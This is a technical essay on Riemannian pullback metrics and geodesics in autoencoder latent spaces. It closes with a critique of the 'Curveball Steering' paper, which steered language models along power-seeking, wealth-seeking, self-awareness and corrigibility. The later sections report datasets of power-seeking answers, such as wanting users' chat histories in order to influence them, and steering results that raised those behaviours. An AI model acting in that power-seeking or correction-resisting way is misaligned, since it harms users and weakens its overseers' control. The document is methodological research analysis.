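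Low reconstruction error does not make latent distances meaningful. In *Geometric Autoencoders*, Nazari, Damrich and Hamprecht (2023) used an autoencoder to compress points from the Earth's continents into two latent coordinates. In the latent map, North and South America each looked bigger than Eurasia and Africa combined. The reconstructions were accurate because the decoder shrank the Americas back to their proper size. A second autoencoder, trained to keep relative areas correct, produced a much better map but had twice the reconstruction error.

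The Gaussian penalty in a VAE does not determine the latent coordinates uniquely either. *Only Bayes should learn a manifold* (Hauberg, 2018) gives an example in which every latent point rotates about the origin by an angle of sin(πr), where r is its distance from the origin. This rotation leaves a standard Gaussian distribution unchanged, and a decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same outputs as before. The two models are equally good, but their latent distances differ. For example, the points (0.5, 0) and (1, 0) start 0.5 apart. The rotation turns the first by 1 radian and leaves the second in place, so they end up 0.84 apart.

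### The pullback metric

Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017), in *Latent Space Oddity*, avoid this arbitrariness by measuring each small latent step by how far it moves the decoded point. Let f be a decoder from d latent coordinates to D data coordinates. Its Jacobian J(z) is a table with D rows and d columns, and each entry gives the rate at which one data coordinate changes with one latent coordinate. For a small step δ,

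f(z + δ) ≈ f(z) + J(z)δ

The decoded point therefore moves by Jδ. The squared length of this movement is

(Jδ)ᵀ(Jδ) = δᵀ(JᵀJ)δ

where ᵀ stands for the transpose, which swaps rows and columns. The matrix in the middle is the pullback metric:

G(z) = J(z)ᵀJ(z)

The pullback metric is a d × d matrix, where d is the number of latent coordinates, so it is 2 × 2 for a decoder from two latent coordinates to 4,096 activation coordinates. Its diagonal entries are the squared stretching factors along the latent axes. The square root of its determinant is the factor by which the decoder scales a small area. Nazari and colleagues plot this factor as a heat map to show where a latent map is misleading.

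The length of a latent path γ(t), with t running from 0 to 1, adds up the lengths of its steps:

L(γ) = ∫ √(γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t)) dt

where γ′ is the path's velocity. This equals the ordinary length of the decoded curve in data space.

For example, the decoder f(z) = (cos 3z, sin 3z) has a single latent coordinate z between 0 and 1. Its Jacobian is the column (−3 sin 3z, 3 cos 3z), so G = 9 sin² 3z + 9 cos² 3z = 9 everywhere. A latent step of 0.01 has length √9 × 0.01 = 0.03, and the path from z = 0 to z = 1 has length 3. This matches the length of the decoded curve, which is an arc of 3 radians on a circle of radius 1.

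If we rescale the latent coordinate to w = 3z, the decoder becomes (cos w, sin w), with a metric of 1, and w runs from 0 to 3. The latent distance between the two ends grows from 1 to 3, but the path length is still 3. An uneven rescaling also leaves the path length unchanged. With z = u², the metric is 36u², and integrating its square root, 6u, from 0 to 1 gives 3.

At u = 0, however, that last metric is 0, so a tiny latent step there does not move the decoded point. A proper metric gives every step a positive length, which requires J to have rank d so that every latent direction changes the output. Shao, Kumar and Fletcher (2017), in *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models*, show that a decoder network meets this requirement if its activation functions are smooth and monotonic and each weight matrix has the highest rank its shape allows. The ranks of the weight matrices need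 to be checked after training, and even if the decoder meets the requirement, its surface may pass through itself.

### Finding the shortest path

Finding a geodesic means minimising length, but this is awkward to do directly. Moving along the same route at an uneven speed gives the same length, so the minimum is not unique. Researchers minimise the energy instead:

E(γ) = ½ ∫ γ′(t)ᵀ G(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt

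For a path of length L, the energy is at least L²/2, and it equals L²/2 only at constant speed. On the arc of length 3, constant speed gives an energy of 4.5. Covering the first third of the arc in half the time and the rest in the other half gives 5. The path with the lowest energy is therefore a shortest path, traced at constant speed.

Shao and colleagues approximate the path by T + 1 latent points z₀, z₁, …, z_T with fixed ends. The energy becomes

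E ≈ (T/2) · (‖f(z₁) − f(z₀)‖² + … + ‖f(z_T) − f(z_(T−1))‖²)

and its gradient with respect to an interior point z_i is

−T · J(z_i)ᵀ (f(z_(i+1)) − 2f(z_i) + f(z_(i−1)))

The expression in brackets points from the decoded point towards the midpoint of its two neighbours. Multiplying by Jᵀ discards the part of this pull that would lift the point off the surface. The algorithm then works as follows:

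1. Space the latent points evenly along a straight line between the two ends.
2. Decode all of them.
3. Compute the gradient for every interior point and move the point a small step against it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gradients are close to zero.

The geodesic distance is the sum of the distances between successive decoded points. This procedure needs only first derivatives of the decoder, while the classical differential equation for geodesics also needs second derivatives and a matrix inverse. No small change can shorten the path it finds, but a shorter path may exist elsewhere. If one route passes to the left of an obstacle and another to the right, the initial line may determine which one the algorithm finds.

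Syrota, Moreno-Muñoz and Hauberg (2024), in *Decoder ensembling for learned latent geometries*, describe the path with a cubic spline, so they only have to optimise the spline's parameters. They also discuss running a graph algorithm on a grid over the latent space, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, which makes this impractical beyond about three latent dimensions.

Shao and colleagues first tested their method on a saddle-shaped surface, training a VAE with two latent coordinates on 50,000 points. The geodesic between two distant points differed clearly from the curve that the decoder produced from a straight latent line. On photographs of faces (CelebA) and house numbers (SVHN), however, straight latent lines decoded to curves very similar to geodesics, so Shao and colleagues concluded that the image surfaces have surprisingly little intrinsic curvature. A rolled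 sheet would give the same result, so these surfaces may still bend through pixel space.

### As many latent coordinates as data coordinates

The number of latent coordinates strongly affects what a decoder's geodesics can show. Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues (2025) prove this for an extreme case in *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models*. The deterministic version of a diffusion model pairs images of pure noise one-to-one with output images. The noise has as many coordinates as the output, so the decoder covers all of pixel space, including images that don't look like anything.

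The pullback length of a latent path is the ordinary length of its decoded curve, and no curve between two outputs is shorter than the straight segment between them. Because the decoder reaches every point of data space, some latent path decodes to that segment, and this path is the geodesic. It may look curved in the latent space, but its length is the straight-line distance between the outputs, which the researcher could have computed without a decoder.

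For example, on the arc of 3 radians, a decoder with one latent coordinate can only produce points on the circle, so the distance between the ends is 3. A decoder with two latent coordinates can reconstruct the arc just as well while covering the whole plane. Its geodesic between the ends is the chord, with length 2 sin 1.5 = 1.995.

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that the pullback metric carries no meaningful geometric information in standard diffusion models unless the latent space is reduced to the intrinsic dimension of the data. When the latent dimension lies between the intrinsic dimension and that of a standard diffusion model, each extra coordinate gives geodesics another direction in which to leave the data. With too few coordinates, the decoder can't reconstruct the data well. The user therefore needs a fairly good estimate of the intrinsic dimension before measuring distances,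 but nearest-neighbour estimates are least reliable when that dimension is high.

### Geodesics that cut across gaps

Matching the number of latent coordinates to the dimension of the data is sometimes not enough. A full circle is one-dimensional, but a single latent coordinate cannot run around it without a break where the two ends meet. Two latent coordinates avoid the break, but they leave a hole in the middle of the latent space where there is no data but the decoder still produces outputs.

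Hauberg argues that the decoder's outputs away from the data ruin the geometry. Training determines the decoder only where there is data. Elsewhere, its output depends on built-in assumptions, and nearly all methods assume that the function is smooth. Hauberg considers two ways a smooth decoder can continue beyond its data. If its output settles at a constant value, the Jacobian and the metric go to zero, so a path through the empty region adds no length. Hauberg calls such regions "teleports". If the output instead continues in a straight line, the surface is flat in the empty region, so a path straight across it is shorter than any path that follows the data around it.

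More data does not help, because none of it falls in the hole in the data. Geodesics would stay on the data only if the decoder changed steeply where there is no data to fit. Smoothness penalties discourage such steep changes, which would also make training unstable. A deterministic method therefore has to give up either the correct geometry or stable training.

Hauberg demonstrated the problem with 200 points on a closed loop in 1,000 dimensions, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every coordinate. This noise moves each point by about 3.2, more than the loop's diameter, and would add about 20 to every squared distance in a neighbourhood graph. It is less of an obstacle for a decoder, which can average over many points. Hauberg also made the task easier by fixing the latent coordinates to the first two data coordinates, which arranged the points in a ring. The correct geodesics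 were therefore arcs of this ring, but an ordinary autoencoder's geodesics ran almost straight across the middle.

On this basis, Hauberg thinks the flatness that Shao and colleagues reported is most likely an artefact. They used only the mean output of their VAE and ignored its uncertainty. The ring example shows that ignoring uncertainty can make a curved shape look flat, but the ring has a large hole by design. The example doesn't establish whether photographs of faces leave gaps large enough to have the same effect.

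### Adding uncertainty to the metric

The remedy is to treat the decoder as uncertain and average the metric over the decoders that are compatible with the data. For one latent and one data coordinate, the metric is the squared slope, and the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. The general formula has the same form:

E[JᵀJ] = E[J]ᵀE[J] + Σ

where E stands for the average over possible decoders, and Σ adds up the covariances of the Jacobian's entries over all data coordinates. Suppose half of the plausible decoders have a slope of 3 in an empty region and the other half have a slope of −3. The average decoder is constant there, with a metric of 0, so crossing is free. The expected metric is 0 + 9 = 9. Where there is plenty of data, the decoders agree, Σ is close to zero and the metric stays as it was.

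A geodesic stays on the data only if the uncertainty away from the data is large enough. For example, suppose the data lie on a circle of radius 1, the average decoder reproduces the plane, and the uncertainty adds v to the metric in every direction inside the circle. The straight path between opposite points then has length 2√(1 + v), and the path around the circle has length π, or about 3.14. The geodesic therefore follows the circle only if v is greater than about 1.47.

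The added term also makes lengths harder to interpret. If a decoder's average output is a straight segment with slope 1 and the slope has variance 0.44, the metric is 1.44, and the path is 1.2 times as long as the segment. The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance is then 1.2 even though the data do not bend. A path can therefore be long because the surface curves or because the data are sparse. Hauberg shows that the path with the lowest expected energy does not necessarily have the shortest expected length, because the energy also penalises variability in the path's speed.

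For a Gaussian process, a statistical model that provides an uncertainty for every prediction, the expected metric has an exact formula. In Hauberg's test, its geodesics followed the ring closely. Neural networks have no such formula. Arvanitidis and colleagues instead use the standard deviation σ(z) that a VAE already provides. If J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of the mean and the standard deviation, the expected metric is

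J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ

The second term depends on how fast σ changes, not on how large it is, so σ has to keep rising with distance from the data. An ordinary network for σ doesn't do this, because it is trained on the same data as the rest of the model and interpolates smoothly between data points. It can therefore output a small σ where there was no training data. Hauberg compares this to taking precise temperature readings at the two poles and inferring a precise temperature at the equator.

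Arvanitidis and colleagues therefore compute 1/σ² from a sum of bell-shaped functions centred on clusters of latent points. Far from every centre, the sum is almost zero, so σ is large. They tested the resulting distances by using them to cluster handwritten digits without labels. For the digits 0, 1 and 2, the F-measure, which scores agreement with the true labels, rose from 77.6% with straight-line distances in latent space to 94.3% with the new distances. For 5, 6 and 9, it rose from 64.9% to 81.1%.

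The table gives Hauberg's results on the ring. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on one curve to the nearest point on the other, so lower values mean the estimated paths lie closer to the true ones.

| Decoder | Correlation with true path lengths | Hausdorff distance from true paths |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.997 | 0.86 |
| Kernel regression without uncertainty, two versions | 0.84 and 0.89 | 5.44 and 3.47 |
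| Autoencoder | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE, ordinary network for σ | 0.975 | 2.83 |
| VAE, bell-shaped functions for σ | 0.983 | 0.79 |

A suitable σ greatly improves the paths but hardly changes the correlation. On a perfect circle, chord length and arc length between random pairs of points have a correlation of 0.98. A decoder can therefore rank distances well even when all its paths take the wrong route. This is a reason to inspect the paths, for example by decoding points along them, before relying on their lengths.

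Even with a good uncertainty estimate, such a metric only penalizes paths that leave the data, so geodesics typically stay near the latent manifold (the part of latent space that the data occupy) but can leave it. *Geodesic Calculus on Implicitly Defined Latent Manifolds* (2025) points this out and instead constrains geodesics to the manifold.

### Ensembles of decoders

Syrota and colleagues report that workarounds such as the bell-shaped functions tend to fail beyond a handful of latent dimensions. They propose instead an ensemble of S decoders that share one encoder and start from different random weights. Each small batch of training data is used to update the encoder and one randomly chosen decoder. Training makes the decoders' outputs similar where there is data but not elsewhere, so the spread of their outputs indicates how uncertain the surface is.

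The natural way to compute a path's energy with an ensemble is to take the squared distance ‖f(z₂) − f(z₁)‖² under each decoder f for each step from z₁ to z₂, then average the results over the decoders. Syrota and colleagues found that the resulting geodesics did not follow the data as closely as they had hoped. They attribute this to the ensemble understating its uncertainty, because all its members learn from the same data points.

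To correct for this, they split the average squared step into parts:

average of ‖f(z₂) − f(z₁)‖² = ‖m₂ − m₁‖² + V₁ + V₂ − 2C

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average outputs at the two points, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the outputs, and C is their covariance. V₁, V₂ and C are summed over all data coordinates. If a decoder's output is too high at z₁, it is usually too high at z₂ as well, so C is large and cancels most of V₁ + V₂. The correction drops C by choosing the decoders for the two ends of each step independently.

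For example, suppose one decoder's output goes from 1 to 1.1 over a step in an empty region, and another's goes from −1 to −0.9. The decoders place the surface in very different positions, but each output moves by only 0.1, so the average squared step is 0.01. If the decoder is instead chosen independently at each end of the step, half of the combinations jump from one decoder to the other, and the average rises to 2.01. Crossing the region now adds much more to the path's length, so the shortest path tends to avoid it.

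With this fix, the energy becomes the energy of the average surface plus a penalty for uncertainty at every point on the path, however close together the points are. If the step is half as long, the uncorrected value falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, but the corrected one falls only from 2.01 to 2.0025. The corrected energy therefore does not converge to the energy of a smooth path as the steps become shorter. It is a sensible way to choose a route, but measuring the route's length requires a separate calculation that uses the same decoder at both ends of each step.

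Syrota and colleagues tested whether ensemble distances are repeatable. They trained each model 30 times from different random seeds and measured the geodesic distance between the same 100 pairs of test images each time. For each pair, they calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the 30 distances divided by their mean, and compared it with the coefficient for the bell-shaped functions.

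| Dataset | Latent dimensions | t-statistic (negative favours the ensemble) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three digits | 2 | −16.8 |
| MNIST, all digits | 2 | −16.3 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 2 | −15.3 |
| MNIST, all digits | 50 | −6.5 |

The ensemble distances varied less in all four comparisons. The published p-values are close to 1 because the null hypothesis was that the ensemble varies less, and the data gave no reason to reject it. The t-statistics are so far below zero that a test of the opposite null hypothesis would be highly significant.

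A method can lower the coefficient of variation without being more accurate. For example, if distances have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, adding 10 to each one reduces the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.1 without adding any information. An uncertainty penalty may have a similar effect. The true distances between these images are unknown, so the test could not check accuracy directly.

### Why the decoders must share coordinates

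The ensemble works because its decoders share one encoder, so a given z represents the same data point in every decoder. Separately trained autoencoders lack this property, so averaging their metrics gives meaningless results.

Two decoders can describe the same circle using different latent coordinates. Decoder A is (cos 3z, sin 3z), with a metric of 9, and decoder B is (cos w, sin w), with a metric of 1. Averaging the metrics gives 5, so the path from latent coordinate 0 to 1 has length √5, or about 2.24. This is not a distance between any two particular points, because coordinate 1 stands for an angle of 3 radians in A and 1 radian in B. The decoders' outputs at coordinate 1 are about 1.68 apart, so the ensemble also appears highly uncertain, even though its members agree completely about the shape.

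One can convert the metrics to the same coordinates before averaging them. If w = h(z) and K is the Jacobian of h, B's metric G becomes KᵀGK in A's coordinates. Here K = 3, so B's metric becomes 3 × 1 × 3 = 9, the same as A's. With real autoencoders, h is unknown, and one has to estimate it by matching data points across the two latent spaces.

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) examines how much of an ensemble's latent disagreement arises merely because its members use different coordinates. Comparing relative proximity instead of each member's own coordinates removes much of the disagreement and lowers the measured uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates from separately trained encoders are therefore likely to be too high unless the encoders' coordinates are aligned first.

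*Curveball Steering* (2026) uses an ensemble of decoders for language model activations. It averages the decoders' pullback metrics and adds a small multiple of the identity matrix, which keeps every step's length above zero. Here too, the average describes a single geometry only if the decoders share their latent coordinates.

### Agreement between training runs

Distances between data points avoid the coordinate problem, since a researcher can look up the same two points in every latent space. A quantity is identifiable if any two models that fit the data equally well must agree on it. Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Metric Structures of Deep Latent Variable Models*, prove that geodesic distances are identifiable under four assumptions:

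- The latent space is compact, which means that it is bounded and includes its edges.
- The decoder is injective, so no two latent points produce the same output.
- The decoder is smooth and its Jacobian has full rank everywhere.
- All the decoders under comparison cover the same surface in data space.

The proof constructs a translation between two models a and b that produce the same distribution of data. To translate a latent point z, one decodes it with f_a and then finds the latent point that f_b decodes to the same output:

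h(z) = f_b⁻¹(f_a(z))

A path in the latent space of a and its translation in the latent space of b decode to the same curve, so they have the same length. The shortest path in one space therefore translates to the shortest path in the other. For the two circle decoders, h multiplies by 3, and the distance between the ends of the arc is 3 in both latent spaces. By the same argument, angles, areas and intrinsic curvature are also the same in both spaces.

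Syrota and colleagues show that straight-line distances in latent space, by contrast, are identifiable only if the decoder's surface is intrinsically flat. *Enforcing Latent Euclidean Geometry in Single-Cell VAEs for Manifold Interpolation* (2025) works within this restriction for gene activity data. It trains the decoder to make its pullback metric the identity matrix, so that straight latent lines are geodesics and no optimisation is needed to find them. Such a decoder can represent a rolled sheet exactly, but it would have to distort distances in data from a sphere.

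The experiments again used 30 training runs, 100 pairs of test images and an ensemble of eight decoders. One model had an injective decoder with two latent coordinates and was trained on three classes of handwritten digits. The other was an ordinary VAE with 64 latent coordinates, trained on the CelebA faces. Its decoder might not have been injective, although the team checked the rank of its Jacobian. In both models, geodesic distances varied less between runs than straight-line latent distances, with t-statistics of −8.6 for the digits and −22.3 for the faces.

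The face results also bear on the dispute over flatness. For the example pair shown in the 2025 paper, the geodesic and the straight latent line decoded to very similar images. Shao and colleagues had found the same, but here the metric included the decoders' uncertainty, so ignoring uncertainty cannot explain the similarity. A single pair is weak evidence, though, and the metric could still allow shortcuts if the ensemble underestimates uncertainty.

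The theorem has limits in practice. It assumes that two models produce exactly the same distribution, which real training runs only approximate. It also concerns the metric of a single decoder, while the experiments used an ensemble, whose uncertainty term depends on how the members happened to disagree. Injectivity holds for some types of model but not for VAEs in general. The distances also take a lot of computation, since each requires its own optimisation, and 30 models with 100 pairs each require 3,000 per dataset.

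The distances also depend on how we measure steps in data space. Syrota and colleagues point out that most data come with units, which makes the choice easier. Activations have no units. Stretching one activation coordinate and shrinking the weights that multiply it to compensate would leave the network's outputs the same but change every geodesic involving that coordinate. Decoders trained on the original and the rescaled activations would each give repeatable distances, but the two sets of distances would differ.

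A useless measure can also easily be repeatable. Syrota and colleagues give the example of a distance that is 0 between identical points and 1 between all others, which is perfectly identifiable. A less obvious danger is that all the runs may share an error. If 30 decoders are all biased toward smooth functions and bridge the same gap in the data, they will give similar distances that are all too short.

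## What the ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance shows

The ratio of geodesic to straight-line distance can indicate whether activation space is curved, but only if both distances are in the same units. *Curveball Steering* reports this ratio for four concepts and concludes that the activations violate the linear representation hypothesis. However, its two distances are in different units, so perfectly flat data can give a ratio far above 1. The paper also introduces a nonlinear steering method that sometimes works much better than a fixed vector. This method does not use the measured distances, so its results need to be judged separately.

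### Distortion ratios for four concepts

The four concepts are corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), power-seeking, wealth-seeking and self-awareness (correctly identifying oneself as an AI). The team used a language model to write multiple-choice questions for each concept, with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. One question is whether the model would like access to users' chat histories, and the power-seeking answer is yes, in order to influence those users. The datasets contain roughly 5,700 to 8,300 examples each, half with each kind of answer.

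The team collected the activations at one layer, trained an ensemble of variational autoencoders (VAEs) on them and averaged the decoders' pullback metrics. They then drew 500 random pairs of activations per concept, encoded each pair as latent points z₁ and z₂, and found the geodesic between them. The distortion ratio is

R = the average of d_geo(z₁, z₂) / ‖z₁ − z₂‖

According to the team, a flat activation space would give ratios close to 1. Many pairs had ratios well above 1, and the distributions differed between concepts, such as corrigibility and power-seeking. The team took this as quantitative evidence against the linear representation hypothesis and as a reason to steer along curves.

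### A flat decoder with a ratio of 3

The pullback metric gives d_geo in activation units, while ‖z₁ − z₂‖ is a distance between latent coordinates. Syrota and colleagues point out that a latent space generally has no physical units, even when the data do.

The simplest counterexample is the decoder f(z) = 3Qz, where the columns of Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so that QᵀQ = I. Its outputs form a flat plane (or a flat space of higher dimension). The pullback metric is

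G = (3Q)ᵀ(3Q) = 9I

The decoder therefore triples the length of every latent step, so the geodesics are straight lines and R is 3 for every pair of points. Dividing the geodesic length by the distance between the decoded points, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, gives the correct ratio of 1. With f(z) = 0.5Qz, R would be 0.5, which would imply that the shortest path along the surface is shorter than a straight line.

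The team states that R should be near 1 for a space that is "locally linear and isometric". A decoder is isometric if it preserves lengths. But a linear decoder need not be isometric, and ordinary VAE training does not ensure that it is.

In fact, training on flat data tends to produce decoders like 3Qz. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, worked out the best solution for a VAE whose encoder and decoder are both linear. The columns of the decoder are the principal components of the data, each multiplied by

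√(λ − σ²)

where λ is the variance of the data along that component and σ² is the variance of the noise that the model assumes. A flat Gaussian cloud with a variance of 10 in each latent direction and noise of 1 thus gives a factor of √9 = 3. The stretching is necessary because training pushes the latent points towards a standard Gaussian, however widely the activations are spread.

If the variances are 10 along one component and 2 along another, the factors are 3 and 1. The ratio for a pair of points lies between 1 and 3, depending on the direction between them. Flat data can therefore produce a wide spread of ratios as well as a high average.

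The ratio also changes with the overall scale of the activations. The team's training objective adds the squared reconstruction error to β times the Gaussian penalty, which is equivalent to fixing σ² at β/2. With β = 1 and a variance of 9.5 in each direction, the linear solution again gives a ratio of 3. Multiplying all the activations by 10 raises the variance to 950 and the ratio to about 31, although the shape of the cloud stays the same. The team does not report whether it rescaled the activations before training.

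Differences between concepts could arise in the same way. With noise of 1, two flat clouds with variances of 10 and 37 have ratios of 3 and 6. The questions for each concept cover different topics, so their activations may well spread by different amounts.

This calculation shows that a ratio above 1 is normal for widely spread flat data, so such a ratio is not evidence of curvature. It does not establish how much of the measured distortion comes from scale, because real decoders are nonlinear. Lucas and colleagues found that their linear analysis also predicted some behaviour of deep VAEs, but they were studying why such models leave latent coordinates unused.

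The denominator has another problem besides scale. Syrota and colleagues proved that straight-line latent distances, unlike geodesic distances, are identifiable only for flat decoders. In the earlier example of a rotated latent space, one model placed a pair of data points 0.5 apart, and an equally good model placed the same pair 0.84 apart. The geodesic distance is the same in both, so R for that pair is 1.68 times as high in the first model as in the second.

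### Two formulas and an unaligned ensemble

*Curveball Steering* defines its metric differently in the main text and the appendix. In the main text, each decoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and the metric is J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ. In the appendix, each decoder has a single output, the training objective has no standard deviation, and the metric is the ensemble average of JᵀJ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. A reader cannot tell which formula produced the published ratios, and the difference matters because the J_σ term can lengthen paths even on a flat surface.

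The appendix also states that the team trained the autoencoders independently, each with its own encoder. In the method they cite, all the decoders share one encoder, so a latent point z represents the same data in each of them. With independent training, z can represent different data in each decoder, even when the data are flat. Suppose the data have variances of 10 and 2 and the noise is 1, as above. One linear VAE may put the wide component on its first latent axis, and another may put it on its second. Their metrics have diagonals (9, 1) and (1, 9), which average to (5, 5), so the averaged metric multiplies the length of every latent step by √5, or about 2.24. Distances along the wide component are then 25% too short, and those along the narrow component are more than twice their correct length.

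The team does not report the number of autoencoders, the latent dimension or which encoder supplied the latent points. The latent dimension matters because extra coordinates can shorten the geodesics (see the previous section). The team promised to release their code once the paper was accepted, and these details should be in it.

### What a correctly scaled ratio would detect

Using ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖ as the denominator would remove the problem of units. The ratio would then measure bending within activation space. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, use a standard formula for nearby points. If r is the geodesic distance between two points and t is the straight-line distance, then

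t² ≈ r² − κr⁴/12

where κ measures how sharply the surface bends in the direction of travel. On a circle, κ is 1 divided by the squared radius. Rearranging the formula shows that the ratio r/t is about 1 + κr²/24. For a circle of radius 1, this gives 1.01 for points 0.5 apart along the curve and 1.04 for points 1 apart. Two datasets from the same surface can therefore have different average ratios simply because the pairs in one are farther apart.

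This κ is extrinsic curvature. A step of length 1 gives the same ratio around a cylinder of radius 1 as along a sphere of radius 1, although only the sphere has intrinsic curvature. Bernas and colleagues treat intrinsic curvature as a separate term, which changes the volume around a point. So even a reliable ratio would not show that the activations' intrinsic geometry is non-Euclidean.

Correctly scaled ratios are also usually modest. On a sphere of any size, the ratio reaches its maximum of π/2, or about 1.57, for opposite points. For random pairs on an ordinary sphere, it averages π − 2, or about 1.14. An average of 3 would require something like a tightly rolled scroll, or gaps that force long detours.

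The bending of the whole cloud does not show how the model represents any one concept. For example, suppose activations have the form (cos t, sin t, s), where t runs from 0 to π and depends on the topic of a question, and s is the degree of power-seeking. The cloud is half of a cylinder, so its average ratio is above 1. Yet power-seeking follows a straight direction, and adding a vector along the third axis raises it equally everywhere. Conversely, if the angle in a flat, filled disc represents the day of the week and the radius represents intensity, the ratio is exactly 1, but no single direction corresponds to "one day later".

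### Steering through kernel coordinates

The team's steering method, also called Curveball, relies on polynomial kernel PCA, which applies principal component analysis (PCA) after adding products of coordinates. With two coordinates and degree 2, for instance, it works with x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, up to constant factors. A straight line in this larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one. The team used degrees 2 and 3 and kept 20 components. For each new token, the method works as follows:

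1. Convert the current activation to its 20 kernel coordinates.
2. Add α times a unit vector that points from the average of the unwanted examples to the average of the wanted ones.
3. Convert the result back to an activation with an approximate inverse.
4. Add the residual, which is the part of the original activation that the conversion there and back loses.

None of these steps uses the autoencoders, the pullback metric or a geodesic, so the method could work well even if every published distortion ratio were wrong.

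The team first compared Curveball with linear steering on artificial data. They placed two classes of points on patches of a sphere with radius 10/κ, where κ is a curvature setting from 0.1 to 20, then mapped the points into 512 dimensions and added slight noise. Linear steering added α times the unit vector between the class averages. The team varied α from 0 to 20 and measured how far the steered points were from the average of the target class. Curveball matched or beat linear steering in 72.9% of the combinations of κ and α. It also kept points closer to their nearest training points. When κ was above 10, they deviated about a third as much as they did under linear steering.

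This experiment varies the sphere's size along with its curvature. As κ rises from 0.1 to 20, the radius falls from 100 to 0.5, but the range of step sizes α stays the same. Before the mapping into 512 dimensions, a step of 20 is a fifth of the radius on the largest sphere and 40 times the radius on the smallest. Linear steering with a step of 20 would also overshoot a tiny flat patch, while a step equal to the distance between the class averages would move one average exactly onto the other, whatever the curvature.

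The approximate inverse also gives Curveball an advantage here. On the artificial data, the inverse returns a weighted average of training points, which stays in the region between those points however large α becomes, and the residual added afterwards does not depend on α. Linear steering has no such limit, so the test shows that Curveball is safer at excessive strengths, but not that it succeeds by following the curve of the sphere.

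### Results on Llama and Phi

The team then steered two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct at layer 10 and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct at layer 22. For each of the four behaviours, they measured the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matched the behaviour. For four traits of open-ended writing, another language model scored the responses from 0 to 100. The table gives the increases, in percentage points for the behaviours and in score points for the traits.

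| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

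Curveball did better in ten of the 16 comparisons, linear steering in five, and they tied once. Most of Curveball's advantage came from the multiple-choice behaviours and from Phi. On Llama, each method did better in four comparisons, and linear steering was far ahead on humour and rudeness. The paper's text gives increases of 12 for Curveball and 17 for linear steering on excitement and sadness, which do not match the table.

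The large gains on multiple-choice questions have several possible explanations. One is that Curveball made bigger changes to the activations. Its α is a distance in kernel coordinates, while the α of linear steering is a distance in activation space, so equal values do not mean equal changes. If the strengths tested were all below the best one for linear steering, the comparison would exaggerate the gap between the methods. On Phi, linear steering was clearly strong enough for some concepts, since it raised the trait scores by 61 to 90 points, but it moved none of the behaviours by more than 3 points.

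The table also shows only the size of the intended effect, not the side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that side effects generally grew with the intended effect. On the smaller model, steering with the usual difference of averages raised the expression of a concept by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered fluency by 0.26 and relevance to the instruction by 0.27 on scales of the same length. Simply prompting the model raised concept expression by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01 and relevance by 0.11. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having greater side effects overall. The paper did not test Curveball, so we don't know how it compares with these methods.

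The Curveball team's explanation is that the method adapts to each activation. On Llama, a fixed α produced steps of different sizes in activation space. For self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, activations farther from their paired targets tended to get larger steps, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.54, and Curveball did better than linear steering on all three. For corrigibility the correlation was −0.42, and linear steering did better. For the four traits it was between 0 and 0.14, and linear steering did better on three of them. The team suggests using this correlation to decide which method to apply. That rule fits the Llama results fairly well, but eight concepts in one model are too few to rely on, particularly as corrigibility was Curveball's biggest success on Phi.

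They also argue that different regions of activation space need different steering directions. They clustered the unwanted corrigibility examples and computed a steering vector for each cluster from its examples and their wanted partners. These vectors pointed well away from the overall steering vector, but the clustering can cause part of this difference. Suppose the true change from unwanted to wanted is the same vector v everywhere, and every activation also has some random scatter. If scatter has shifted a cluster of unwanted examples to the left, their partners don't share that shift, so the cluster's steering vector is v plus a push to the right. Even if the clusters do need different vectors, the space could still be flat.

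The steering results thus support only the claim that an intervention that varies with the activation can shift some answers further than one particular fixed vector. They do not establish that curvature is the reason. The team links the gains to higher distortion but reports ratios only for the four behaviours, not for the traits on which linear steering did best.

### A fairer test of both claims

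A sound measurement of distortion would divide each geodesic distance by the straight-line distance between the decoded endpoints. In an ensemble, the decoders should share one encoder, and both distances in each ratio should come from the same decoder. The extra length due to uncertainty should be reported separately. Comparisons between concepts should use pairs of endpoints that are similar distances apart, and the procedure should also be run on the flat Gaussian control described earlier. Only a ratio clearly above the control's would then need to be explained by curves, clusters or gaps.

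Kernel PCA offers a useful baseline for steering because it reduces to ordinary PCA at degree 1. Running the same procedure at degrees 1, 2 and 3 would therefore isolate the contribution of the nonlinear terms. A fair comparison of side effects requires the methods to make equal-sized changes in activation space or achieve the same intended effect. Wurgaft and colleagues isolate the effect of the path more directly by fixing two endpoints in activation space and comparing the straight line between them with a path through naturally occurring activations and a path derived from the model's outputs.

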